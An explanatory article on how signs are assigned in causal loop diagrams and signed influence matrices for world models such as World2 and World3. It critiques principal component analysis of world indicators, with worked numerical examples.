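# Causal loop diagrams and signed influence matrices in world models: how the signs are derived and where they mislead

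## What a causal loop diagram and a signed influence matrix are

In a causal loop diagram, words name quantities that can rise or fall, such as population or pollution, and an arrow runs from each cause to each quantity it affects. A plus or minus sign on each arrow shows the direction of the effect. A signed influence matrix holds the same information in a table, with causes in the rows, effects in the columns, and +1, −1 or 0 in each cell.

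Causal loop diagrams come from system dynamics, a method of simulating change over time that the engineer Jay Forrester created at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1950s. He first applied it to hiring and layoffs at a General Electric appliance plant. World models are the largest-scale attempts to use the method, simulating population, the economy and the natural environment together over decades. In a world model, modelers usually set the sign of each causal link before they assign any numbers. Reversing a single sign can turn a process that speeds itself up into one that holds itself back.

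### The sign on an arrow

A link from X to Y carries a plus if raising X, with every other cause of Y held fixed, makes Y higher than it would otherwise have been, and a minus if it makes Y lower. The sign shows only the direction of the effect, not its size or whether it is desirable.

The phrase "than it would otherwise have been" matters because a population can keep growing after births fall. Take a country with 100,000 births and 80,000 deaths a year, so that its population grows by 20,000 a year. If births drop to 90,000, the population still grows, by 10,000 a year. Someone who compared only the two movements would see births fall while the population rises, and might write a minus. The correct sign is a plus, because the population is now smaller than it would have been with 100,000 births.

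Shorter definitions leave out this point. Ford (2019), in *A system dynamics glossary*, says a plus means that the two variables move in the same direction, and some practitioners write S and O, for "same" and "opposite", instead of the signs. This shorthand works for most links but fails for births and population, which is one of the system dynamicist George Richardson's complaints about the notation.

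### Stocks, flows and delays

The shorthand fails there because population is a stock, an accumulated amount, while births are a flow, a rate that adds to the stock. Deaths are a flow that drains it. Forrester (2009), in *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, compared stocks and flows to the water in a bathtub and the water running into it, and also to a company's balance sheet, which lists stocks, and its profit and loss statement, which lists flows. A population can keep growing for years while births decline, just as a tub keeps filling while someone slowly turns down the tap.

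Modellers call the lag between a cause and its effect a delay, and mark it with two short strokes across the arrow. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) used a delay to argue that world population could not level off before 2000, even on the most optimistic assumption about falling fertility, because most of the people who would be parents in 2000 were already alive.

### Loops, and the rule for telling them apart

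A feedback loop is a chain of links that leads back to its starting variable. The loop is reinforcing if a change in that variable comes back around to push it further in the same direction, and balancing if the returning effect opposes the original change.

Money in a bank account grows through a reinforcing loop. A larger balance earns more interest, and more interest makes the balance larger, so both links are plus. In an example from Meadows and colleagues, $100 at 7 per cent interest becomes $107 after one year and $114.49 after two. Population and deaths form a balancing loop. More people means more deaths (plus), and more deaths means fewer people (minus). In a population of 10,000 with no births, where 5 per cent die each year, 500 people die in the first year and 475 in the second, because fewer people remain.

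In *The Second Cybernetics*, an essay on feedback in nature and society, Maruyama (1963) gave the general rule that a loop is reinforcing if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and balancing if it has an odd number. A plus link preserves the direction of a change and a minus link reverses it, so an even number of reversals cancels out and an odd number leaves the change reversed. Multiplying the signs around the loop gives the same answer.

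Maruyama used a city as an example. More people produce more garbage, garbage breeds bacteria, bacteria cause disease, and disease reduces the number of people. That loop has one minus, so it is balancing. But more people also bring modernisation, which brings sanitation, which reduces bacteria and therefore disease, so more people survive. This second loop has two minuses, from sanitation to bacteria and from disease to people, so it is reinforcing. People, bacteria and disease are on both loops.

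In The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, the MIT management professor John Sterman calls counting a loop's negative links "the fast way" to find its sign. He recommends "the right way", which is to pick any variable, imagine a small change in it, and follow the change link by link until it returns. One mislabelled arrow makes the count wrong for every loop that runs through it, whereas tracing the change at least requires a second look at each link.

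Neither method shows how a system with several loops will behave. As Maruyama pointed out, that depends on the strength of each loop, and the balance between them can shift as the system changes. For example, investment builds capital, which makes more investment possible, until profits grow so large that income tax stops the growth. A balancing loop can also oscillate if its lag is long enough and its correction strong enough.

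### Three variables as a diagram and as a matrix

Three variables are enough for a world in miniature: population N, economic output Q and pollution P. Four links connect them.

- N→Q (+): more people do more work, so output is higher.
- Q→N (+): more output pays for more food and medicine, so more people survive.
- Q→P (+): more production releases more pollution.
- P→N (−): pollution shortens lives.

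The loop N→Q→N is reinforcing because it has no minus signs, and the loop N→Q→P→N is balancing because it has one. Whether the population grows, levels off or crashes depends on which loop is stronger and when, and only a numerical calculation can determine that. The sign on Q→N is the easiest of the four to dispute, since richer societies also tend to have fewer children.

The same four links make a three-by-three matrix:

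| Cause ↓ / Effect → | N | Q | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **N** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Q** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **P** | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row lists one variable's direct effects on the others. The row for N is [0, 1, 0] because population acts directly only on output. The row for Q is [1, 0, 1], and the row for P is [−1, 0, 0]. A zero means there is no direct link, though an indirect one may exist. For example, population has a zero under pollution, but more people lead to more pollution by raising output.

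The table also contains the loops, and the product of the cells along a loop gives its type. For N→Q→N the product is 1 × 1 = +1, and for N→Q→P→N it is 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1.

Some writers put effects in the rows instead of the columns, and a reader who mixes up the two conventions reverses every arrow. The matrix above would then show more people reducing pollution and more pollution raising output. Checking the loops would not reveal the mistake, because each loop would run backwards with its sign unchanged.

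### World2 and World3

World models began with the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials that the Italian industrial manager Aurelio Peccei brought together in 1968. The Club wanted a way to study population, poverty, pollution and resource use as one connected problem. According to its *A seed planted for the planet*, it first turned to the systems analyst Hasan Ozbekhan. When his approach yielded nothing the Club could act on, it invited Forrester to a meeting in Bern in 1970. Forrester said system dynamics could be used to study the problem.

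Forrester wrote the first draft on the flight home. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* calls this draft World1 and its refined successor World2. Forrester presented a working model to the Club at a two-week conference at MIT that summer and published World2 the next year in the book *World Dynamics*. World2 has five stocks, covering population, capital, agriculture, natural resources and pollution.

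The Club then got funding from the Volkswagen Foundation for a larger study. Forrester was busy with other work, so he passed the project to Dennis Meadows, a former doctoral student, whose team built World3. Jørgen Randers, a member of the team, recalls in the Club of Rome's *Jorgen Randers* (2025) that the Club's members were unimpressed when they saw the work at their 1971 annual meeting. Donella Meadows, a biophysicist on the team and Dennis Meadows's wife, then wrote a version for general readers, *The Limits to Growth*, which the team launched in Washington in March 1972.

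World3's curves are plotted against calendar years, from 1900 to 2100, which makes them easy to mistake for forecasts. Its makers called the output prediction "only in the most limited sense of the word" and said they were looking for the broad shape of events: steady growth, a smooth levelling off, or overshoot and collapse. Lane (2019), in *New truths begin as heresies*, insists that neither World2 nor World3 was a forecast, but admits that people easily take such results for forecasts.

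### From a drawing to a simulation

Meadows and colleagues described building World3 in four steps, though in practice they moved back and forth between them. They listed the main causal relationships and traced the loops, put numbers on each relationship, had a computer calculate all of them together over time, and tested policies. A causal loop diagram belongs to the first step. It contains no quantities and often does not show which variables are stocks. The arrows in the published World3 diagrams had no signs.

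The signed matrix contains no more information than the diagram, but a computer can multiply it. A modeller can also replace the 1s with weights, such as 0.3, to make some links stronger than others. Each link still has a single number, so its effect is equally strong at every level of the cause.

A full simulation drops that restriction. For each stock it has an equation of this form:

new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

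World population in 1970 was 3.6 billion and growing by 2.1 per cent a year, so a one-year step adds about 76 million people. Further equations determine the flows. In *Computation and the Human Predicament*, Hayes (2012) rewrote World3 line by line and counted about 150 equations, of which only 12 are for stocks and 21 for flows. Most of the rest carry information from one part of the model to another. The model also has more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

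Plus and minus signs leave out much of this. In World3, extra food lengthens lives a great deal where people are hungry and hardly at all where they are well fed. The sign is plus in both cases, but no single weight fits both. Life expectancy also depends on health services, crowding and pollution. Hayes found that the model multiplies these three influences and nutrition together, then keeps the result between 20 and 80 years. Adding them would fit the same signs but could give very different results. If health services fell to nothing, an additive rule would only remove their contribution, while a multiplicative rule without the limits would reduce life expectancy to zero.

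Many different simulations share one causal loop diagram. *Compositional System Dynamics* (Li, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) sets out formally how a modeller can derive the signed diagram from the fuller model by discarding distinctions. Going the other way requires adding information the diagram lacks. This is also why Forrester maintained that nobody can tell what World2 will do from its diagram, or even its equations, without running it.

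### Four terms for reading the evidence

A sign is a causal claim, and the evidence for it is often yearly data. Four terms help distinguish the claim from the evidence.

Correlation is a number from −1 to +1 that measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relation. In Sterman's example from The Systems Thinker, ice-cream sales and murders rise and fall together because hot weather increases both, so closing ice-cream parlours would not prevent any murders.

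The sign on a link is the sign of a partial effect, which is the effect that a change in one variable has on another while all other causes stay fixed. For example, ice cream sales and murders are positively correlated, but on equally hot days, selling more ice cream has no effect on murders, so the partial effect is zero.

A total effect is what a change in one variable does to another through every path, direct and indirect. Exercise burns off weight but also increases appetite, so its total effect on weight includes the extra meals. In the three-variable example, output raises population directly but lowers it through pollution. Bernasconi, Ceri and colleagues call this case disagreeing routes in *Empowering Systemic Design with Causal Loop Diagrams Formalization and Analytics*. Suppose one extra unit of output adds 0.3 units of population directly and 0.5 units of pollution, and each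 unit of pollution removes 0.4 units of population. The route through pollution then removes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 units of population, and the total effect, for one pass along each route, is +0.1. If each unit of pollution removes 0.8 units instead, the total is −0.1, even though all the signs in the matrix are the same.

A random walk is a series in which each value is the previous value plus an unpredictable step. If a gambler wins or loses a pound on each toss of a fair coin, the amount of money they have follows a random walk. It can rise or fall for an hour purely by chance. Many economic series look rather like this, usually with an upward drift added.

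## Choosing the variables and reducing them with principal component analysis

Three variables allow six direct links, because each can act on the two others. In general, n variables allow n(n−1) links, so five allow 20, ten allow 90 and twenty allow 380. For each possible link, the modeller has to choose plus, minus or no link.

*Signed digraphs and the growing demand for energy* (Roberts, 1971) presents a causal loop diagram of energy demand. Mathematicians call such a diagram a signed digraph. It has seven variables (energy capacity, energy use, energy price, population, jobs, factories and the quality of the environment), which allow 42 possible links. A more detailed diagram of air pollution has 25 variables, including smog, crop damage and taxes on three types of car, and allows 600. Roberts drew only the links he considered important. He thought a thorough study would also require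 cutting the list of variables.

### Theory, ranking, clusters and factors

Some modellers let a theory choose the variables. A common choice is the Kaya identity, which breaks carbon dioxide emissions into four factors:

CO₂ = N × (Q/N) × (E/Q) × (CO₂/E)

N is population, Q output and E energy use. The denominators cancel, so the equation is true by definition. A modeller can use it as a short list of quantities that any account of emissions has to cover, but it doesn't show what causes what. If population rises by 10 per cent and output stays the same, output per person falls by about 9 per cent and the identity still holds. Whether output would stay the same depends on the sign on N→Q, which the identity doesn't determine.

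Roberts proposed starting with a group session in which people name every variable they think is relevant, perhaps for one sector such as transport. The modeller then keeps the most important ones, by intuition at first and later by a formal ranking. When people rank variables, they judge them one at a time, but a variable often matters because of the loops it belongs to. Few people would put sanitation near the top of a list of facts about a city, but dropping it from Maruyama's diagram of garbage and disease removes the reinforcing loop that runs through it.

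Roberts also suggested two statistical methods. In cluster analysis, the modeller sorts the variables into closely related groups and replaces each group with one new variable. In factor analysis, the modeller looks for a few hidden variables that determine all the others, and draws the diagram with those alone. Factor analysis assumes that such variables exist and that each observed series is a weighted sum of them plus its own noise.

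Principal component analysis is closely related to factor analysis but does not assume that underlying factors exist. It only rewrites the data in a more compact form, though researchers often use it to estimate those factors. Some world modellers have used it to find feedback loops as well as to shorten the list of variables.

### Principal component analysis step by step

The input is a table with one column for each of N variables and one row for each year.

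1. **Standardise.** Subtract from each series its own average, then divide by its standard deviation, which measures how far the series typically lies from that average. Population in billions and output in trillions of dollars then have the same unit. Without this step, the variable with the largest numbers would dominate the result.
2. **Compute the correlations.** Arrange the correlation of every pair of variables in an N-by-N table, R, with 1s on the diagonal.
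3. **Find the eigenvectors.** An eigenvector of R is a list of N weights, v, that R only stretches: R v = λ v, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. A correlation matrix has N of them at right angles to one another. By convention the squares of the weights in each list add up to 1.
4. **Form the components.** For each year, multiply the standardised values by the weights in v and add up the results. That sum is the component's value for the year, and the weights are its loadings.
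5. **Work out the shares.** The variance of a component, which measures how much it varies over the years, equals its eigenvalue. Each standardised variable has variance 1, so the eigenvalues add up to N, and a component's share of the total variation is λ/N.

The component with the largest eigenvalue has the greatest variance of any such weighted sum. The next has the greatest variance among sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The modeller keeps the first few and drops the rest.

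### The case of two variables

With two variables the whole calculation fits on a few lines. Suppose output Q and population N have a correlation of 0.9. Their correlation matrix is

| | Q | N |
|---|---|---|
| **Q** | 1 | 0.9 |
| **N** | 0.9 | 1 |

Multiplying this matrix by the weights (1, 1) gives (1.9, 1.9), which is 1.9 times the original weights. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.1, −0.1), which is 0.1 times the original weights. So (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. Scaling each so that its squared weights add up to 1 gives (0.707, 0.707) for the sum and (0.707, −0.707) for the difference. The sum Q+N accounts for 1.9/2 = 95 per cent of the variation, and the difference Q−N accounts for 0.1/2 = 5 per cent.

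In a year when output is 1.2 standard deviations above its average and population is 1.0 above, the sum component is 0.707 × 2.2 = 1.56 and the difference component is 0.707 × 0.2 = 0.14. A modeller who keeps only the sum and reconstructs both variables from it gets 0.707 × 1.56 = 1.1 for each. The error of 0.1 in each seems small, given that the number of variables is halved.

For any correlation r, not just 0.9, the eigenvalues are 1+r and 1−r and the loadings stay the same. At r = 0.5 the components' shares of the variance are 75 and 25 per cent, and at r = 0.99 they are 99.5 and 0.5. If r is negative, the first component is the difference instead of the sum. Ice-cream sales and murders are positively correlated because hot weather raises both, so they would also yield a large "sales plus murders" component and a small "sales minus murders" one.

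Similarly, when there are more variables and all are positively correlated, the first component gives them all loadings of the same sign. Every later component is at right angles to the first, so it must have both positive and negative loadings. It therefore contrasts some variables with others, whatever the variables are.

### Fourteen indicators and three components

George W. Pasdirtz, a consultant with a doctorate from the University of Wisconsin, has used this method to build models of the world and of many countries, which he calls Dynamic Component Models. He publishes them on a group of personal blogs, most of them titled *State Space Models*, which cite a 2007 work of his for the technique. Pasdirtz (2026), in *blog roll world system dynamic*, explains that analysts have avoided fitting system models to historical series because the series are so highly correlated. If two possible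 causes always move together, it is hard to tell from the data which one is responsible. Components are uncorrelated with one another, so they avoid this problem.

A model of this kind has two parts. The measurement matrix H holds the loadings and converts components into indicators. The system matrix F moves the components forward in time:

w[t+1] = F w[t]  
y[t] = H w[t]

Here w is the list of components, y the list of indicators, and t the year. Either equation can also include random disturbances and outside inputs. The entry in row 2, column 3 of F is the effect of component 3 on component 2, so effects are in the rows and causes in the columns.

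Pasdirtz's world model, which he describes in *World1 Model* (2026), has fourteen indicators:

- population, urbanisation and an index of globalisation;
- gross world product, agricultural output and oil production;
- the world prices of wheat and oil;
- global temperature, carbon dioxide emissions and total carbon emissions;
- the ecological footprint, the number of Earths needed to sustain production, and the Living Planet Index, which tracks wildlife populations.

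The fourteen indicators have fifty values each, or 700 data points in total. Three principal components account for 97.3 per cent of the variation. A full matrix for fourteen indicators, including each one's effect on its own next value, would have 196 entries, whereas the matrix F for three components has nine.

*State Space Models* (2026), another post by Pasdirtz, gives the correlations behind this result. The indicators are all highly correlated, except for some low correlations with the Living Planet Index. Pasdirtz concedes that summarising 8.3 billion people with fourteen indicators looks ridiculous, but replies that economists routinely summarise the world economy with one, gross domestic product. This is a fair reply to a general objection to summarising.

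The choice of indicators affects the components. Two uncorrelated, standardised series give two components that each explain 50 per cent of the variance. If one series is entered twice, the eigenvalues become 2, 1 and 0, and the component for the duplicated series explains 67 per cent. Pasdirtz's list contains two measures of carbon emissions and includes the ecological footprint both directly and as a number of Earths, so some of the 97.3 per cent comes from counting nearly the same thing twice.

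### The "Malthusian controller"

Pasdirtz interprets his components as feedback mechanisms. In *Technology Long Waves* (2025) he fits a model to output (Q) and population (N) alone, using estimates for 0 to 2000 from the Maddison Project, a database of historical national accounts. The model has two components, growth and Q−N. He calls the second the Malthusian controller after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to outgrow its means of support. *What is a System* (2025) explains that when population grows faster than output, the gap is a signal for population to fall or output to rise. His plot of Q−N shows a Malthusian crisis that began in the late Middle Ages, deepened, and ended in the nineteenth century.

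The growth component and Q−N are the sum and difference that principal component analysis produces from any two positively correlated series, so finding Q−N in the data is not evidence that population and output regulate each other. *State Space Models* (2025), also by Pasdirtz, lists twenty such controllers, including a Marxist one (output minus labour), a Keynesian one (output minus government spending) and a Fascist one (output minus war). Output rises along with most things over a century, so a difference component would appear for nearly every pair on the list.

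Standardising causes a further difficulty. Each standardised series averages zero, so their difference also averages zero and has to be negative in some periods, unless the two series are identical. In this invented example, output per person rises in every period:

| Period | Population | Output | Output per person | Standardised output minus standardised population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.42 |
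| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.0 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 3.0 | −0.37 |
| 5 | 5 | 24 | 4.8 | +0.37 |

People got richer throughout, but anyone who read the last column as Pasdirtz reads his plot would see a long crisis followed by a sudden recovery. The column dips because output stays low for longer than population and then climbs more steeply, which is roughly what happened over the last two thousand years. There may well have been a Malthusian crisis in the late Middle Ages, but Pasdirtz's plot cannot show whether there was one.

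The loadings show only that a gap exists between output and population, Q−N. Whether Q−N is a controller depends on its behaviour over time, which F describes. If the gap tends to close after it opens, something may be correcting it.

### Signs that belong to the arithmetic

If v is an eigenvector of R with eigenvalue λ, then so is −v, because R(−v) = λ(−v). Both explain the same share of variation, and which one a program returns depends only on how it does the calculation. Pasdirtz's model of the United States in the twentieth century has a component equal to 0.663 times exports minus 0.555 times population, and he remarks that it turns negative after 1960. A different program could have returned 0.555 times population minus 0.663 times exports, which turns positive after 1960.

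The arbitrary sign of each component also affects F. If the sign of component 2 flips, so does every entry for its effect on another component or another component's effect on it. The entry for its effect on itself stays the same because it flips twice. A plus or a minus between two components therefore has no meaning on its own. The product of the signs around a loop doesn't change, because a loop through component 2 enters and leaves it once each, and the two reversals cancel.

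Within one component, the signs of the loadings relative to each other are fixed. These relative signs are easily read as causal, but they show only which variables tended to be high together. For 1460 to 1540, Pasdirtz's *World-System* model in *The Long Sixteenth Century* (2025) has a first component of output plus population minus global temperature, which he calls an environmental controller of growth. The minus sign means that temperature tended to be low when output and population were high. It would appear whether cold weather had held growth back, cold had helped growth, or growth had continued for unrelated reasons while the climate cooled.

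Loadings are computed from a table of correlations, so unlike link signs, they do not describe effects with other causes held fixed. Copying the signs of the loadings into a signed influence matrix would therefore fill it with claims that the data do not support.

### From three components back to fourteen indicators

A modeller who wants link signs between indicators can try to recover them from F. The components are H′y, where H′ is H with its rows and columns swapped, so the two equations of the model combine into

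y[t+1] = H F H′ y[t]

The matrix H F H′ has a row and a column for every indicator, which makes it 14 by 14 in Pasdirtz's model. Nearly every indicator has some loading on every component, so nearly all of the 182 links between different indicators get a nonzero value. These values all come from the nine entries of F and the 42 loadings.

The two-variable case shows how little these numbers say about causes. Suppose the sum component grows by 2 per cent a year and the difference component shrinks by 20 per cent, with no link between them. F then has 1.02 and 0.80 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Working back to output and population gives

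next output = 0.91 × output + 0.11 × population  
next population = 0.11 × output + 0.91 × population

The two positive links form a reinforcing loop, although F contains no links between components. If the growth rates of the two components were swapped, both links would be −0.11. The signs depend only on which component lasts longer. The two links must also be equal in strength, which would imply that population and output affect each other equally.

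A zero in F is equally uninformative about the indicators. To make his world model settle to a steady state, Pasdirtz sets to zero the two entries through which the second and third components act on each other. One component combines wildlife, wheat prices and oil production, minus temperature, and the other combines oil and wheat prices, minus oil production and the ecological footprint. He says this is not a reasonable policy recommendation. It is also hard to say what policy the change would represent, because it alters the implied links among all the indicators in both components at once.

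Several different causal diagrams correspond to the same component model, which Pasdirtz considers an advantage of components. Someone who only wants to extrapolate the past can ignore the choice between diagrams. But predicting the effect of changing one variable requires choosing a diagram, and the component model does not contain the information needed to choose one.

### Uncorrelated is less than independent

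*What is a System* calls the components statistically independent and concludes that growth and business cycles can be analysed separately. Principal component analysis guarantees only that the components are uncorrelated, which is a much weaker condition. For example, if one component takes the values −1, 0 and 1 over three years and another takes 1, −2 and 1, their correlation is zero. But the second always equals three times the square of the first, minus two, so the first determines the second.

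The guarantee also covers only values in the same year. One component's past can still affect another's future, and the entries in F that link different components describe such effects. Pasdirtz's steady-state experiment deletes two of these entries, which would have changed nothing if the components had been independent over time.

### Six data points

The same blog post applies the method to Forrester's world model. Pasdirtz calls it World1, but the book he cites, *World Dynamics*, contains World2. He reports that three components of its variables, which include population, capital, pollution and natural resources, explain 100 per cent of the variation. This model is based on six data points plus initial conditions.

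With so few data points, a perfect score is easy to get. Two points always lie on a straight line, so any two series that change between two dates have a correlation of exactly +1 or −1, and one component explains all the variance. Three points need at most two components and six need at most five, however many variables there are and whatever they measure. The figures here came from a simulation, whose smooth curves need even fewer. F is also poorly tested, because six points give only five steps between dates for fitting the three coefficients in each component's equation. The post calls the resulting system stable in one passage and unstable in another.

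### Components from unrelated series

When indicators wander or trend, a high share of explained variation doesn't show that they have common causes, even with more data. In *Spurious Factor Analysis*, Onatski and Wang (2021) proved that a few principal components absorb nearly all the variation in large sets of random walks with no common factors, and that the standard statistical criteria then wrongly indicate a few real factors.

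In a follow-up paper, *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots*, Onatski and Wang (2024) note that the eigenvalues for unrelated random walks approach the proportions 1/π², 1/(2π)², 1/(3π)² and so on. These add up to 1/6, so the first component accounts for 6/π², or about 61 per cent, of the variation, the second for 15 per cent and the third for 7 per cent. That is a total of about 83 per cent, even though the series are unrelated.

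This happens because a random walk's value this year is close to its value last year, so most of its variation is slow, such as a long rise or fall or one broad hump. A few slow curves can be mixed to approximate almost any such path. The components are those curves, which are shaped like cosine waves. The first makes half a wave over the sample, the next a full wave, and the next one and a half. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows the same pattern in a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, where the first five components trace cosines of rising frequency and falling size. These waves are uncorrelated but not independent, since cos x exactly determines cos 2x.

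Onatski and Wang recount that the economist Harald Uhlig had met this problem years earlier, while discussing a study of 245 quarterly economic series from 1980 to 2007. He generated artificial series that were as persistent as the real ones but unrelated to one another, and compared how much variation the principal components explained in each set. The results were so similar that he first suspected a mistake in his code.

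Principal component analysis can find apparent common factors in unrelated series even when they are not all exact random walks. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, simulated 100 unrelated series at 100 dates, half of them random walks and half pure noise. Three components seemed to explain 38 per cent of the total variation. Nearly all of that came from the random walks, which made up only half of the total, because noise has no slow movement to share. With 1,000 dates, the criterion for counting factors still found at least two in every sample, though there were none. In another test, half the series tended to drift back to their average, but so slowly that each kept 99 per cent of its distance from it at every step. Even with 1,000 dates, one component seemed to explain about a third of the variation.

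Pasdirtz's 97.3 per cent is higher than 83 per cent, but that doesn't show his components are genuine, because much of his data consists of accumulated quantities, and accumulation raises the figure. *Detecting Spurious Factor Models* (He and Zhang, 2023) calculates the share of variance that components explain in unrelated series of different smoothness. A stock filled by a random-walk flow is smoother than a random walk, and in unrelated series of that kind a single component explains 96 per cent. These results assume many more series than Pasdirtz's fourteen, so they are only a rough benchmark for his model. He also fills gaps in his historical data with smooth curves, which adds slow movement that nobody observed.

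World indicators may still have common causes. Population and output, for example, plainly affect carbon emissions. Principal component analysis can also find a real common factor. When Hamilton and colleagues gave half of their series a single shared random walk, the method found exactly one factor in every sample. He and Zhang's test for spurious factors ruled out the spurious explanation they tried for American bond returns, but could not rule it out for employment in 58 American industries. The share of variation explained is high whether the common factors are real or spurious, so it cannot distinguish the two.

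### Checks, and what they cost

Onatski and Wang (2021) advise running the analysis on both the levels of the series and their changes from one period to the next. If the components differ, those from the levels are suspect. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2020) found serious spurious relationships even where only a small part of a large data set was mildly persistent, and they argue for converting series to changes before the analysis. As a quick visual check, Raviv, in *Beware of Spurious Factors*, suggests plotting the extracted components beside components from pure random walks. If they look alike, the extracted components may be spurious.

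Hamilton and colleagues instead forecast each series from its own past and run the analysis on the forecast errors, so the modeller does not have to decide which series are nonstationary. In every simulated sample, even with only 100 dates, their method correctly found no factors when forecasting one step ahead. For forecasts two years ahead, which capture the business cycle better, they recommend at least 50 years of monthly or quarterly data. Pasdirtz has fifty values per indicator, half as many as their shortest simulation.

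Using changes or forecast errors removes the slow movement that produces the spurious components, but that slow movement is also what a world model is meant to explain. Year-to-year changes in output and population mostly reflect recessions, wars and epidemics, and contain much less information about whether a century of growth will eventually undermine itself.

One check that keeps the data as levels is to measure how much variance each component has in data that were not used to compute it. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017) tried this on simulated random walks in 100 dimensions. In one version, the walk moved ten times as far in 14 of the dimensions as in the other 86. Ordinary principal component analysis put most of the variation of such walks into a single component, but the check clearly showed the 14 dimensions. When the walk moved equally in all directions,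 the check gave every component about the same variance. A world modeller could compute the components from the first decades and measure their variance in the later ones, although fifty yearly values leave little to set aside.

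## Giving each link a sign by reasoning and expert judgement

Principal component analysis can shorten a list of variables, but it does not give the signs of the links between them. Most system dynamicists work those out by reasoning. They take one link at a time, imagine a rise in the cause, and ask whether the effect would be higher or lower than without that rise, other things equal. They also write down how the cause acts. For example, a rise in pollution would make population lower than it would otherwise be, because dirty air and water make people ill and shorten their lives.

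Writing down the mechanism behind each arrow helps modellers notice and leave out arrows that rest only on correlation. In The Systems Thinker, Sterman asks whether economic growth lowers birth rates, or whether literacy, women's education and the rising cost of bringing up children do. If schooling lowers birth rates and growth merely tends to accompany schooling, an arrow from growth to births would be wrong, even if the two had reliably moved together in the past.

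The habit of signing links by imagining a rise, never a fall, comes from teaching. Richardson (1997), in *Problems in Causal Loop Diagrams Revisited*, observes that beginners who trace a change around a loop often reach a link thinking "when C drops, D rises" and write a plus because D rose. If they start with an increase in C instead, they think "when C rises, D falls" and correctly write a minus. Richardson advises them to sign each link separately in this way before working out whether the loop is reinforcing or balancing.

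### Links without a clear sign

Some links have no single sign. Suppose a firm sells 100 units at £10 each, for a revenue of £1,000, and then raises its price to £11. If sales fall to 95 units, revenue rises to £1,045, so the link from price to revenue is positive. If sales fall to 85 units, revenue falls to £935, so the link is negative.

Sterman says that when a link's sign is ambiguous, the arrow usually combines several causal paths. His example is the effect of price on revenue. A higher price brings in more money per unit sold, which is a plus, but usually reduces the number of units sold, which is a minus. Once the modeller draws both paths, each link has a fixed sign. The diagram still does not show whether revenue rises or falls, which depends on the sizes of the two effects, but it now shows what the modeller needs to measure.

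Other links change sign as the cause grows. In Maruyama's diagram of a city, more people create pressure for modernisation, modernisation attracts migrants, and migrants add to the population. Roberts pointed out that population growth promotes modernisation only while the population is moderate. In a very large city, further growth strains the budget so badly that modernisation programmes sit idle and the city decays.

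In an invented example, a city's modernisation is 4P − P², where P is its population in millions. Modernisation rises from 3 at one million people to 4 at two million, then falls to 3 at three million. The link from population to modernisation is therefore positive below two million and negative above it. The loop through modernisation and migration amplifies growth below two million, where it has no negative links, and restrains growth above two million, where it has one. A signed matrix has one cell for the link from population to modernisation, so whichever sign the modeller enters is wrong for part of the range.

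Splitting the link helps here too. Population raises both the demand for modern services and the strain on the budget, and the strain reduces modernisation. Those signs can stay fixed, but the balance between the paths shifts with the size of the city. Roberts instead replaced the fixed weight on the arrow with a function of the level. He considered plain signs a reasonable approximation as long as the variables stay within a fairly narrow range. World models rarely meet that condition, since the population they simulate has grown about fivefold since 1900.

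### Why "moves in the same direction" fails

In a 1986 article, Richardson objected to reading a plus sign as "same direction". He objected again in 1997, when the S and O labels had become popular.

His example is an epidemic, in which infections move people from the pool of those who can still catch the disease into the pool of the sick. The diagrams he criticised put an S on the link from the infection rate to the number of sick people. By that label, the number of sick people should fall when the infection rate falls late in the epidemic. Instead it keeps rising, because new infections still add to it (in this simple version nobody recovers). The link from the infection rate to the number of people who can still catch the disease has an O, so that number should rise as the infection rate falls, but it keeps shrinking.

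The fault is widespread because every feedback loop in a complete system dynamics model contains at least one stock. An inflow adds to its stock and an outflow subtracts from it, whether the flow is rising or falling, so nearly every loop has at least one link that the S and O labels describe wrongly. Richardson prefers plus and minus signs because each can have two meanings. A plus, for example, can mean "adds to" for a flow into a stock, or "moves in the same direction" for an ordinary link.

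He concedes that the careful definition, which compares the outcome with what would have happened otherwise, also gives the right sign. But he objects that it hides the real issue, which is that one variable is a stock and the other a flow. A reader can apply the definition correctly without seeing why the number of sick people keeps increasing.

A modeller can give a link the wrong sign by judging it from remembered trends in the two variables. For example, births may fall while the population grows, which could lead the modeller to enter a minus for the link from births to population. The loop in which more people have more children, who become more people, then has an odd number of minus signs, so the matrix represents a process that drives population growth as one that limits it.

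### Schaffernicht's case against the diagrams

Martin Schaffernicht thought the problem went deeper than the wording. In *Causality and diagrams for system dynamics* (2007), he reports that the business students he taught at the University of Talca in Chile strongly preferred the "same direction" reading even after he had taught them the correct one. He would show them a graph in which one variable jumps upwards while another, already falling, begins to fall less steeply. Most chose a minus, because one line went up and the other down. The answer is a plus, because the second variable ends up higher than it would have been without the jump.

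He then counted how many such pictures there could be. If the affected variable starts out flat, a cause that steps up or down and an effect that does the same give four combinations. If the affected variable may already be rising or falling, there are 12, and if it may also respond with either a jump or a change of slope, there are 24. Students have to sort all of them into plus and minus.

Schaffernicht's stronger objections apply even to people who use the right definition. A causal loop diagram describes what happens when something changes, but a constant flow also has effects. With a steady 100,000 births a year and no deaths, a population grows every year although the number of births never changes. With no births it stays constant, yet the diagram is the same. The diagram also doesn't show that a change in births affects the population gradually, so people who reason from it tend to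 expect immediate results. He concluded that only experienced modellers should use the diagrams, that teachers should drop them, and that no one should use them to reach decisions. He began replacing the diagrams in his own course with small stock-and-flow models that students could run.

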